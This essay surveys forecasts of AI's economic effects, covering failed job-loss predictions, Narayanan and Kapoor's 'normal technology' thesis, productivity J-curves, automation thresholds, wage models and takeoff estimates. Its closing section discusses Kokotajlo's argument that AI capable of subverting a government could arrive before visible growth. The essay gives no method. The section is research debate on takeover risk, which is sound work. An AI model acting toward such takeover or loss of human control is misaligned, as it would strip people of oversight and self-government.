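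Some of this pattern comes from the choice of examples. People remember Hinton's remark because it was confident and wrong. Frey and Osborne also gave telemarketers a 99% probability of automation, and the number of telemarketers halved between 2019 and 2024, but few people write about that. Famous predictions of AI's abilities also tend to be too high, as were most of the predictions for 2025 that Taylor graded. The underestimates of ability come mainly from surveys. Comparing surveys about ability with famous warnings about jobs would produce the pattern even if forecasters were equally good at predicting both.

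Routine employment forecasts, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics makes for hundreds of occupations, would be a fairer test. Wynne and Derr found that the Bureau's errors were unrelated to Frey and Osborne's scores, so its forecasters, who assume the usual pace of change, were not systematically too pessimistic or too optimistic about the jobs most exposed to computers. However, they were forecasting a decade in which AI could do little office work, so the result is weak evidence about the 2030s.

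The choice of examples can't fully explain the difference in accuracy, because Kokotajlo predicted both the technology and its social effects in one essay and did better on the technology. But he overestimated some social effects and underestimated others, so the essay is better evidence that social effects are hard to predict than that people always exaggerate them.

Several of the failed warnings mistakenly treated exposure to AI as displacement. Hinton assumed that because AI might do one task, it would end a whole profession. Readers of Frey and Osborne made the same mistake with the 47% figure, encouraged by the paper's own wording. So did a commentator in Taylor's collection who predicted in 2025 that the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months. The trucking report instead made the job losses conditional on rapid deployment, but was wrong that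 this might happen by 2030. The fears about elections assumed that if people could make fakes, they would use them and the fakes would persuade voters. Amodei's warning would be the same mistake if it rested only on what AI can do, but the fall in junior hiring gives it some support.

Defenders of these forecasts often reply that the effects are late, which is plausible for trucks. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) describes a decade of delays and failed companies followed by "signs of life", and Aurora has set targets that anyone can check. A driver who ignored the warnings of 2017 was right to do so, but ignoring such warnings would be riskier for a 20-year-old choosing a career now.

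Radiology is less clear. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. But he now expects a combination of AI and a radiologist to read most scans, which changes the outcome he predicted in 2016 as well as the timing. Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, is closer to Hinton's original view. He says AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* disputes this, arguing that AI isn't ready to do so at any meaningful scale. Changing the rules could have a large effect soon afterward if Katz is right, but would make much less difference if his critics are.

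## Why do some researchers expect the later effects to be gradual too?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think forecasts like Hinton's leave out most of the time a technology needs to change an occupation. They gave their reasons in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades, as those did.

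*AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects will be slow even if AI itself improves quickly. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some of them became more sympathetic to the essay. The two researchers who wrote it replied in their newsletter of the same name that these readers had probably misunderstood it. A weak model doesn't support their view, and neither a breakthrough nor the fact that most forecasters underestimated AI's test scores counts against it.

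### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages: invention, products, adoption and diffusion.

Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested in 2025 that even this stage might slow down, because AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. Progress instead sped up in 2026, at least at Anthropic, where METR estimated that its pace had roughly doubled. But the argument for gradual effects depends mainly on the other three stages.

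Developers then have to turn a method into a product. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 introduced automatic model selection. For harder work, developers also need practice in real conditions, as with self-driving cars. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is unwritten, and firms and patients may not want to share their data, so developers may have to learn this again in each industry and sometimes in each company.

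At the adoption stage, people have to change their habits. A study found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was a quarter of that, or 0.125% to 0.875%. The share of people who have used AI can therefore be eighty times as large as the share of work it affects.

Diffusion takes longest because whole organisations, professions and legal systems have to change, and often no single person can decide to change them. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the problems the delay causes.

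### Why a capable system may not be a useful one

An AI agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks might succeed on the same 70% every time, or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten. Narayanan drew this distinction in his conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), and said that none of the agent benchmarks his team had examined separates the two cases. If an insurer with 1,000 claims used the first kind of agent, it could settle 700 of them and staff could handle the other 300. With the second kind, staff would have to check all 1,000 to find the 300 mistakes, which might take almost as long as doing the work themselves.

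His team measured whether agents give consistent results, cope with small changes in their environment, recognise their own failures, and fail in ways that people can undo. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. This is good evidence that accuracy and reliability can improve at different rates. The significance of the smaller rise depends on where reliability started, because a ten-point gain removes a fifth of failures if reliability was 50%, and two-thirds if it was 85%.

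Companies can get around the problem by narrowing the job. Narayanan says that an agent cannot currently be general-purpose, do high-stakes work, and run without people all at once. Allianz's software for spoilage claims is neither general-purpose nor used for high-stakes work.

Organizations adopt AI most cautiously where mistakes hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as judging the risk that someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used the methods behind modern language models. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis built by Epic, which sells software to hospitals. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many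 false alarms. The developers had let the model use whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which an early warning system cannot know. The case gives hospitals a reason to adopt such tools slowly, but it also shows that they don't always do so, because they had already installed this one.

Benchmarks hide these problems. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which mostly tests knowledge of the law. Sorting legal requests by subject is easy to grade, but preparing a court filing has no single right answer, and automating it would change the profession far more. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the easier a task is to measure, the less it usually resembles professional work. Forecasters face the same difficulty. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.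 Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040, but that is little evidence of how well AI will do lawyers' work.

This part of the argument for gradual effects has weakened since 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor described the gains from AI in experiments with professionals as typically modest, but Merali measured much larger ones. Those larger gains came mostly from short tasks that needed no other software, so AI could still help less in jobs than in tests.

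### What happened with electricity and computers

The main historical evidence comes from the economist Paul David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity did little for the productivity of American factories until the early 1920s. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove the machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and left everything else in place, which saved them little. The large gains came when they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory around the order of the work. They also had to find new ways to hire, train and supervise people.

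David was trying to explain why, as the economist Robert Solow joked in 1987, "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David replied that someone in 1900 could have said the same of electric generators. The rise in American productivity growth that contradicted Krugman's prediction began about eight years after Solow's remark.

These are only two cases, and people remember them because the gains eventually came. Many inventions never appear in the productivity statistics because they never matter much, so a period without visible effects does not by itself mean that large effects will follow. David also attributed much of the delay to factory owners who saw no profit in scrapping steam-driven plants that still worked. GEICO's 600 old computer systems are a similar obstacle, but a company can replace software piece by piece without constructing a new building.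 The two cases are therefore stronger evidence that reorganisation takes time than that it takes forty years.

### The productivity J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described another reason for the delay. Firms have to invest in reorganising themselves, and economic statistics miss most of that investment.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 a year. For three years, ten of them stop their usual work to connect databases, rewrite procedures and train colleagues to use AI. From the fourth year they return to their usual work, and the new methods let every employee produce $120,000 a year.

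| | Before | Years 1 to 3 | From year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees doing the usual work | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Output that statistics count | $10m | $9m | $12m |
| Reorganisation that they miss | none | $1m a year | none |
| True output | $10m | $10m | $12m |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year, stays there for two more, then jumps by 33%. On a graph, the line dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly like a J. True output never fell, because the ten employees were producing something valuable that nobody counted.

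The later jump is misleading too, because it overstates the gain in productivity. The firm put $3 million of work into the reorganisation, and part of the extra $2 million a year is the return on that investment. If such an investment has to earn 20% a year to be worthwhile, $600,000 of the $2 million is return, and productivity has really risen by 14% rather than 20%. If the investment were missing from the statistics, the whole 20% would appear to come from better technology.

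The effect on jobs is also delayed. During the first three years, the firm needs all its employees. From the fourth year, it could produce its original $10 million of output with about 83 of them, and whether it cuts jobs depends on whether it can sell the extra output. A forecaster looking in the second year would find lower productivity and no job losses, and might conclude that AI was a waste of money.

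Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software would put American total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. So the distortion in official figures can be large and last for decades when firms keep investing.

AI may be somewhere on the same curve. The share of companies in McKinsey's survey that report an effect on profit did not grow over the past year. This could be because many firms are still paying for reorganisation, or because AI is not much use to them. Only the J-curve explanation implies that firms are now spending heavily on retraining, new procedures and connecting their systems. A firm that has bought chatbot subscriptions and changed nothing else has made no hidden investment that could raise its profits later.

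### What a long lag implies about today's effects

In the keynote, Narayanan said that reorganisation around AI has hardly begun, even in software development, where programmers took up AI early. If he is right, the effects measured so far come from people using AI in workplaces that have otherwise stayed the same. The Danish study of older chatbots would then be like a study of factories that had replaced a steam engine with an electric motor without changing anything else.

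The argument that the effects will be gradual therefore does not support the idea that they will end up small. Dario Amodei, one of the most prominent people on the other side because of his warning about office jobs, agrees about the lag. He told a summit in India that even if AI stopped improving, "the economic impact could be much greater than it is", according to Outlook India's *AI's Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026). Amodei has a commercial reason to say this, but Narayanan, who has none, said much the same in the keynote. He said that the economic potential is already there and that people will realise it over a couple of decades even without better models.

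The two disagree about speed, which largely determines how much harm the change does. If claims adjusters lost a fifth of their jobs over twenty years instead of one, the loss would be about 3,900 jobs a year, fewer than the number of adjusters who ordinarily leave. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to reach different industries at different times, which would let displaced workers find work elsewhere. But a gradual change in the whole economy can still be sudden for one trade, and their essay mentions that copywriters and translators had already lost many jobs.

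### Software engineering as a test

If capability alone could replace workers quickly, we should see it happening in software, where AI is most advanced, developers have adopted it fast, and few regulations stand in the way. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published in AI as Normal Technology in June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI speeds up only one of the job's three parts, writing the code. The other two are deciding what to build and delivering it, which includes checking it, maintaining it and being accountable for it.

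Narayanan estimates that writing and fixing code takes up about a third of a software developer's work. If AI made that third ten times as fast and left the rest alone, 100 hours of work would take about 70, and a developer's output would rise by 43%. Even if coding took no time, output could rise by only 50%. The estimate is uncertain, since studies have found that developers spend from 9% to 61% of their time on coding. At 61%, output could rise by at most 156%. The limit would disappear if AI learned to do the deciding and delivering too.

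Employment data mostly fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Federal Reserve economists found that the number of software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the study leaves out self-employed people, so it may overstate the slowdown. Even so, three points a year would add up to about 9% over three years. That is a large effect for an occupation they present as a case of AI not replacing people, though it is far from the mass layoffs they set out to refute.

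They also doubt that AI is behind most of the layoffs that companies blame on it. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers who file notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if AI is a reason. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had done so, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers covered by the notices. Nationally, employers attributed about 21% of the job cuts they announced in 2026 to AI. Companies may be exaggerating AI's role to investors or hiding it from the state. One survey suggests exaggeration, as 59% of US hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI because it sounds better than financial trouble.

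A survey of more than 1,000 executives for Harvard Business Review is harder to reconcile with the four-stage account. About 21% had made large workforce cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made them because of AI they had put to use. Narayanan and Kapoor read this as a sign that executives believe the hype. But firms can make such cuts before AI diffuses, and people lose their jobs even if the forecast is mistaken. Job losses might therefore arrive earlier than the argument predicts, and some might reverse when the software disappoints.

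### Objections about speed

Sarma and colleagues expect shorter delays than for electricity partly because ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users so quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this figure counts curious people who tried a free product, and that ChatGPT apparently took about another year to reach 200 million. They accept that instant access has made diffusion faster, but judge the difference to be slight. David's history suggests that it may be larger, since much of electricity's delay came from expensive equipment that AI users do not have to replace.

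They also thought that AI might help companies install it. An agent that can read old code could connect GEICO's systems far faster than a team of programmers. This would shorten the technical work, which is a real part of the delay. But the agent would not settle who is responsible for a wrongly refused claim, persuade a regulator, or find out how an experienced adjuster handles a suspicious fire if nobody has written it down. In 2025, OpenAI still needed to send its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their work.

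A third route to faster change is to start new companies rather than reorganise existing ones. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), agrees with Narayanan that change will take decades rather than years, but asks why new companies built around AI could not eventually replace much of the human judgement that existing firms rely on. The insurer Lemonade is a modest example, with over half of its claims automated. New firms don't have old habits to change, but they still have to win customers, raise capital and obtain licences, which limits how fast they can grow. They could grow much faster in an industry such as software than in insurance, because a new software company needs little of any of these.

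Mounk's question is also about how far the change will go. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people do, including managing other AIs. Theahura sees no reason it couldn't, since companies can pay people to record themselves doing a task and train the next model on the recordings. Narayanan expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify precisely, and to stay accountable for results. He also thinks they *should*, and told the conference audience that a world in which AI systems own and run companies would already be dystopian and that policy should prevent it. To that extent, the human bottleneck in his argument is a political choice, and it would last only as long as governments and firms were willing to forgo the savings from removing it.

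### What would change the authors' minds

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that humans evolved without needing to be perfect forecasters, so AI could probably surpass them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people forecast with data and software as well as their brains, and that skilled teams with simple tools already come close to the best possible forecasts. Researchers can test both predictions, but they would learn little about the economy from the results, because companies might still take decades to reorganise even if AI beat every human forecaster next year.

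These researchers' economic predictions are harder to check. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think the outcome depends on political decisions that nobody can predict. That is reasonable, but it means few events in the next several years could show they are wrong.

The main exception is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if this happens, and that they would then probably be wrong about nearly everything. This partly conflicts with their original essay, which applied the argument even to research that speeds up without limit. They seem to think that delays outside the laboratory would probably remain even if research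 became much faster. Narayanan gives the example of medicine, where clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, however clever the drug's designer is.

In a 2026 note about an Anthropic chart of how much of the company's work AI does, Narayanan predicted that automating every task in most office jobs would not cause a sudden break, because people would handle the work that falls between those tasks. He made an exception for research done entirely without people, which he thinks governments should regulate.

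Researchers disagree about how close that is. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 survey of the debate. The technologist Ramez Naam replies that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process, and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each gain in AI's abilities has cost more than the last.

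## How could small early effects be followed by abrupt ones?

Some effects of AI may depend on it passing a threshold, such as becoming reliable enough to work unsupervised or cheap enough to replace the people who do a job now. If so, AI could improve steadily for years with little visible effect and then change a great deal within a short time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual effects instead, because organisations change slowly.

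### Long jobs and small errors

In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer modeled production in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can ruin the product. He named the model after the rubber seal that failed in cold weather and caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to break apart in 1986. Kremer used the model to explain why output and pay rise steeply with skill, since a worker who makes few mistakes wastes less of everyone else's effort.

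The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent doing a long job. If every step must go right and errors are independent, the chance of finishing a 20-step job correctly is the chance of getting each step right, raised to the 20th power.

| Steps the agent gets right | Chance of finishing a 20-step job | Failures in 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 878 |
| 95% | 36% | 642 |
| 99% | 82% | 182 |
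| 99.9% | 98% | 20 |

If an agent must get 20 independent steps right to finish a job, raising its success rate per step from 90% to 99% makes it nearly seven times as likely to finish, though the gain looks modest on a test of single steps. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point per step but removes almost nine-tenths of the remaining failed jobs. A firm might care most about that last improvement, since it could decide whether staff still have to check every job.

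In real jobs, mistakes can often be corrected. An agent that noticed every failed step and retried it once would get 99% of steps right instead of 90%, which would raise its success rate on a 20-step job from 12% to 82% without any gain in skill. There would also be no threshold if an agent's errors always fell on the same jobs. Narayanan's team found that agents' reliability has improved more slowly than their accuracy, so a jump in the number of jobs they can finish could come well after high test scores.

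The order of the steps matters too. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) model a firm that can give AI a run of neighbouring steps, which they call a chain. The chain may include a step that people do better if it falls between steps that suit AI. As AI improves, the firm may therefore gain little until it can hand over a longer chain, and then gain more. As their model predicts, they also found that AI is more likely to do a step in practice when it does the steps next to it.

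### When AI becomes cheaper than people

A steady fall in the price of AI can have an abrupt effect on jobs, because a firm has little reason to replace people with AI until it costs less than they do, and then it has a strong reason. Suppose an AI system can do a job as well as a person who earns $30 an hour. The system costs $100 for an hour's worth of the same work, and its price halves every year. After one year it costs $50, and the firm still uses people. After two years it costs $25, and the firm could replace them all at once.

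Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, base a model of economic growth on this choice. They point out that a firm switches when the two costs are equal, so the switch does not raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than people would. In the example, the firm saves only $5 an hour when it replaces its staff, but almost $24 two years later, when AI costs $6.25. People could therefore lose their jobs well before the productivity statistics show much benefit.

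A firm that uses AI has to pay for checking and mistakes as well as for running the AI. Suppose a person does a 20-step job for $40, while an AI attempt costs $2 and takes $10 of a person's time to check. If the AI gets any step wrong, a person does the whole job. When AI gets 90% of steps right, the job costs about $47 on average, so the firm is better off without AI. The two methods cost the same at about 94%. At 99%, the job costs about $19 with AI, and people do less than half as much work as before.

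Firms also have to pay to install AI. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that this gives them the most reason to automate the last tasks in a job. Imas imagines that automating one task costs $10 million. Suppose 100 employees earn $80,000 each and divide their time equally among 20 tasks. Automating one task frees 5% of their time, worth $400,000 a year, and takes 25 years to pay for itself. If AI already does the other 19, automating the last one saves the full $8 million a year in wages and pays for itself in 15 months. One reader of the article concluded that white-collar workers would become more and more valuable until their jobs abruptly disappeared.

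As with Jasani's analysts, the loss is sudden only if the firm had not already pooled the remaining work. The firm might have kept all 100 people if they created more value by spending all their time on the remaining task.

The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply Kremer's model to AI in *O-Ring Automation* (2026) and find that automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating the others. Firms may therefore adopt AI for several tasks at once, even if AI improves smoothly.

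Imas worries more about truck drivers and warehouse workers, whose jobs consist of a few core tasks, than about management consultants, who score higher on AI exposure. The argument about drivers is sound within its limits, but driverless trucks have not yet passed the threshold for most routes.

### Bottleneck tasks

Economists have applied similar reasoning to the whole economy. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, reports that David Autor used Kremer's model in 2015 to argue that when machines make some steps in a process cheaper or more reliable, the steps that people still do become more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) connects automation to William Baumol's observation that industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slower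 ones take up more of it. Growth may then depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Bottleneck tasks could make output rise slowly at first and then quickly as AI takes over more of the work. Suppose everything the economy makes requires 100 tasks in fixed proportions, and 100 workers do one each. If AI takes over 50 of the tasks at negligible cost, two workers can do each of the remaining 50, so output doubles. In general, if AI takes over a share *s* of the tasks, it multiplies output by 1/(1−*s*).

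| Share of tasks that AI does | Output compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

If AI took over another two percentage points of the economy's tasks every year, growth would look ordinary for a long time. Output would grow by 2% in the first year and about 4% in the twenty-fifth, but by 25% in the forty-sixth and 100% in the forty-ninth, even though the pace of automation never changed.

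By the same formula, if 5% of tasks always need people, output can never exceed 20 times its starting level, however good AI becomes at the rest. That is still about as much as average American income has grown since 1870. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies checking AI's work as the bottleneck that is hardest to remove, and argues that it would hold back growth even if AI did 99% of everything else. Under the formula, a 1% bottleneck would cap output at 100 times its starting level.

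The formula assumes that AI costs almost nothing to run, that people have all the equipment they need, and that workers whose tasks AI takes over can do any of the others equally well. Jones and Tonetti drop the last assumption and leave those workers out of the calculation. They also let the economy substitute a little between tasks, and they weight each kind of work by its share of GDP instead of counting tasks. Unlimited free software would then raise GDP by about 2% at most, because software is only about 2% of the economy. They put mental work at a third of GDP, and if AI did all of it with unlimited productivity, GDP would rise by 18%. If all the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as the resources already in use, Jones and Tonetti's method would give a rise of about 78%.

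The effects of automation depend heavily on how easily people can change occupation. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, covers two extremes, one in which workers move freely between tasks and another in which they can never leave their original task. Tasks that are not yet automated hold back growth more when workers are slow to move. Abrupt growth and abrupt job losses may therefore occur in different circumstances, since the economy grows fastest when displaced people quickly find other work.

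Past experience with computers supports the idea that bottlenecks matter. An ordinary desk computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet average American income has kept growing at about 2% a year, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). But computers took over a limited range of tasks, and the simple formula predicts the same result for the early stages of automation. This experience is therefore weak evidence about what happens when few tasks are left to automate.

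Jones and Tonetti also simulated the later stages, with automation speeding up research as well as production. In one simulation, machines keep improving relative to people at their past rate. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. They ran this simulation with three endings. Growth explodes if machines eventually take over every task, and it falls towards 0.5% a year if people always have to do some of them. In the third ending, the share of tasks that people do shrinks forever without reaching zero. The three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so growth figures for most of this century would not show which one the economy was on.

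In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, well above recent US growth, so the economy has not followed this path so far. Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth could explode, "but slowly".

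The dates are rough because they depend on how many tasks machines took over in the past, which Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate. They call this a "heroic measurement". Their central estimate is that machines in the private business sector have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT's figures were double the true ones, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points.

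Critics think the simulated growth is too slow. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because automation could happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously each takes bottlenecks. Nobody knows yet which tasks will be bottlenecks or for how long, and evidence from earlier technologies can't settle it.

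### Wages can rise before they fall

Automating part of a job can make the person who does it more valuable. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the value of someone's work depends on the qualities of all their tasks multiplied together. Suppose an employee divides the day equally among four tasks, and AI takes over two of them at 80% of the employee's standard. The employee now has twice as long for each of the other two and does them twice as well. The work is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 × 2, or about 2.6 times as much as before. Few people do a task twice as well in twice the time, so the model probably exaggerates the gain. But it explains how employees in jobs highly exposed to AI can benefit, and why Gans and Goldfarb think that exposure scores overstate job losses.

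In Jones's examples, radiologists' pay can rise when AI does 75% of their tasks, but Uber drivers' pay would fall because AI could do all of theirs.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows that wages across the whole economy could follow the same course. It assumes that machines take over tasks in order of how much computing they require, starting with the least. Greater output from the automated tasks raises the value of the tasks that still need people, but displaced workers crowd into those remaining tasks, which lowers the value of each worker's labor. When too few of these tasks are left to occupy everyone, some people have to do work that machines can also do, and wages fall to what it would cost to have a machine do that work.

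In one of their examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour, and tasks are hard to substitute for one another. The table applies their equations to this example, with output and wages set to 1 before any automation.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 |
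| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 |

A forecaster at the 80% stage would have seen wages rise more than sixfold, with no reason in the wage figures to expect a fall. Wages then fall by about 85% while machines take over the next few tasks, and total output keeps rising.

The turning point depends heavily on the assumptions. If the economy had equal amounts of capital and labour, and could substitute between tasks more easily, wages would peak at about 1.5 when machines could do only 30% of tasks. They would be back at 1 by the time machines could do half. The example holds the amount of capital fixed, but in practice people would invest in more machines, which makes workers scarce again and can postpone or prevent the fall. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and investment.

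They simulated the race in four scenarios. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise indefinitely. If machines take over all tasks within 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before automation is complete, while the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the last scenario, machines quickly take over many tasks but leave a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then start rising again around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. People could also choose to keep some jobs for humans, such as judges and priests, and wages could keep growing if there were enough of these jobs.

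A healthy labour market is therefore weak evidence about later stages. The low unemployment of late 2026 is consistent with wages rising forever or with wages peaking in ten years and then collapsing. It does count against the fastest scenarios, in which trouble would come early, and each further year without a collapse counts against them more.

### How long might AI stay in between?

All of these mechanisms allow more time to prepare if AI can do some tasks but not others for decades. In a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated how long this period might last, counting the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of mental tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. AI can "readily" automate a task if firms would profit from using it, they could make the necessary changes within a year if they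 gave it priority, and there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task.

Davidson guessed that the more capable AI would take about 10,000 times as much effective computing to train, where effective computing means computing power adjusted for better methods. He then divided this distance by the speed at which developers would cover it. Without help from AI, they would need about eight years in a simple version of the calculation, or 12 in a more careful one. When he allowed AI to speed up research and investment, the estimate fell to five years. When he varied the uncertain inputs, the median was 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5.

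His own best guess was three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. All of these figures assume that AI will be able to automate every mental task by 2100.

The estimate is a useful reason to doubt that AI will take as long over the last tasks as it took over the first. But it depends on a guess about how much more computing the last tasks will need, and Davidson thought anything from ten times to 100 million times as much was plausible. His model also ignores delays in deploying AI, so it predicts AI's abilities rather than their effects, which could take much longer to arrive.

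### Why the total could still change gradually

Because different jobs and firms have different thresholds, sudden changes in each can add up to a gradual change overall. An economy might have 100 equally large occupations, each of which takes one year to lose all its jobs. If those years are spread evenly over 25 years, the economy loses 4% of its original jobs each year. People may find new ones at about the same rate, and the national figures would change little. If the losses are spread over three years instead, the economy loses a third of its original jobs each year.

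How far the thresholds spread out depends partly on the speed of progress. If the AI system described earlier, whose price halves every year, can do the work of people earning from $15 to $60 an hour, it becomes cheaper than the best-paid workers only two years before it becomes cheaper than the worst-paid. If its price fell by 10% a year, the gap would be about 13 years. Differences in regulation, records and willingness to take risks would add to the spread. But many firms buy AI from the same few developers, so a single new model could push many tasks past their thresholds together.

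The hardest tasks may also take a long time to automate. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which machines improve by learning from data. In the model, the last part of automation is always slow, even when machines eventually take over every task. This would delay the steepest part of the curve, though growth still becomes explosive and long-run wages stagnate.

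Physical work is the most likely lasting bottleneck. It has long been harder to build machines that walk over rough ground than machines that do arithmetic, a pattern called Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that even with unlimited computing power, the economy would still need human labour if there were even one essential physical task that machines could never do affordably. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Korinek and Suh think physical tasks are difficult largely because of the computing they require. If so, cheaper computing would eventually reduce the difficulty.

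A physical bottleneck would limit growth more than it would protect office workers. If half of all workers did mental tasks and AI took over all of them, output could at most double under the simple formula. Doubling it would require the displaced half of the workforce to learn physical work. Electricians' pay would then depend on whether investment created enough new buildings for all the newly trained electricians to wire.

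## Could the gravest effects arrive before the economic ones?

Thresholds in automation concern jobs, wages and output. Some of the effects that people fear most from AI, such as the takeover of a government or an engineered epidemic, would not have to result from economic changes. If one of these could come before the economic effects, low unemployment and ordinary growth would be weak evidence that the risk of it was low.

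Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, made the best-known case that the gravest effects could come first in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He argued that forecasters should care above all about the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to change how AI turns out. He pictured it as a period of gradually shrinking influence rather than a single day, and thought it would probably begin before AI noticeably sped up economic growth.

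### Two results of the same cause

Faster growth and a point of no return would both result from better AI, but they might require different abilities, and each would follow after its own delay. For example, if AI that can run most offices and factories arrived in 2032 and companies needed eight years to put it to use, growth would pick up in 2040. If AI that can subvert a government arrived in 2035 and did so within a year, the point of no return would come in 2036, four years before the growth. But if companies needed only two years, growth would come first, in 2034. Anyone who expects both at about the same time therefore has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays are similar.

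This is hard to dispute, but it shows only that the order is uncertain. Kokotajlo described a number of scenarios to argue that the point of no return is likely to come first. In several of them, this happens because new abilities tend to appear first in systems that are very expensive to run. An AI that cost a million dollars a day would be too expensive to replace office workers, so it would not affect the growth figures, but a political faction might think its advice well worth $365 million a year.

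In others the reason is that speeding up the world economy takes time, because companies would have to design products, build factories and displace competitors whose factories are already paid for. Conquest can be faster, as when Hernán Cortés took Mexico in two years. Many wars last longer, as Kokotajlo admits, but he argues that this variation supports his case. It supports the claim that growth is a poor guide, but not the stronger claim that the point of no return comes first.

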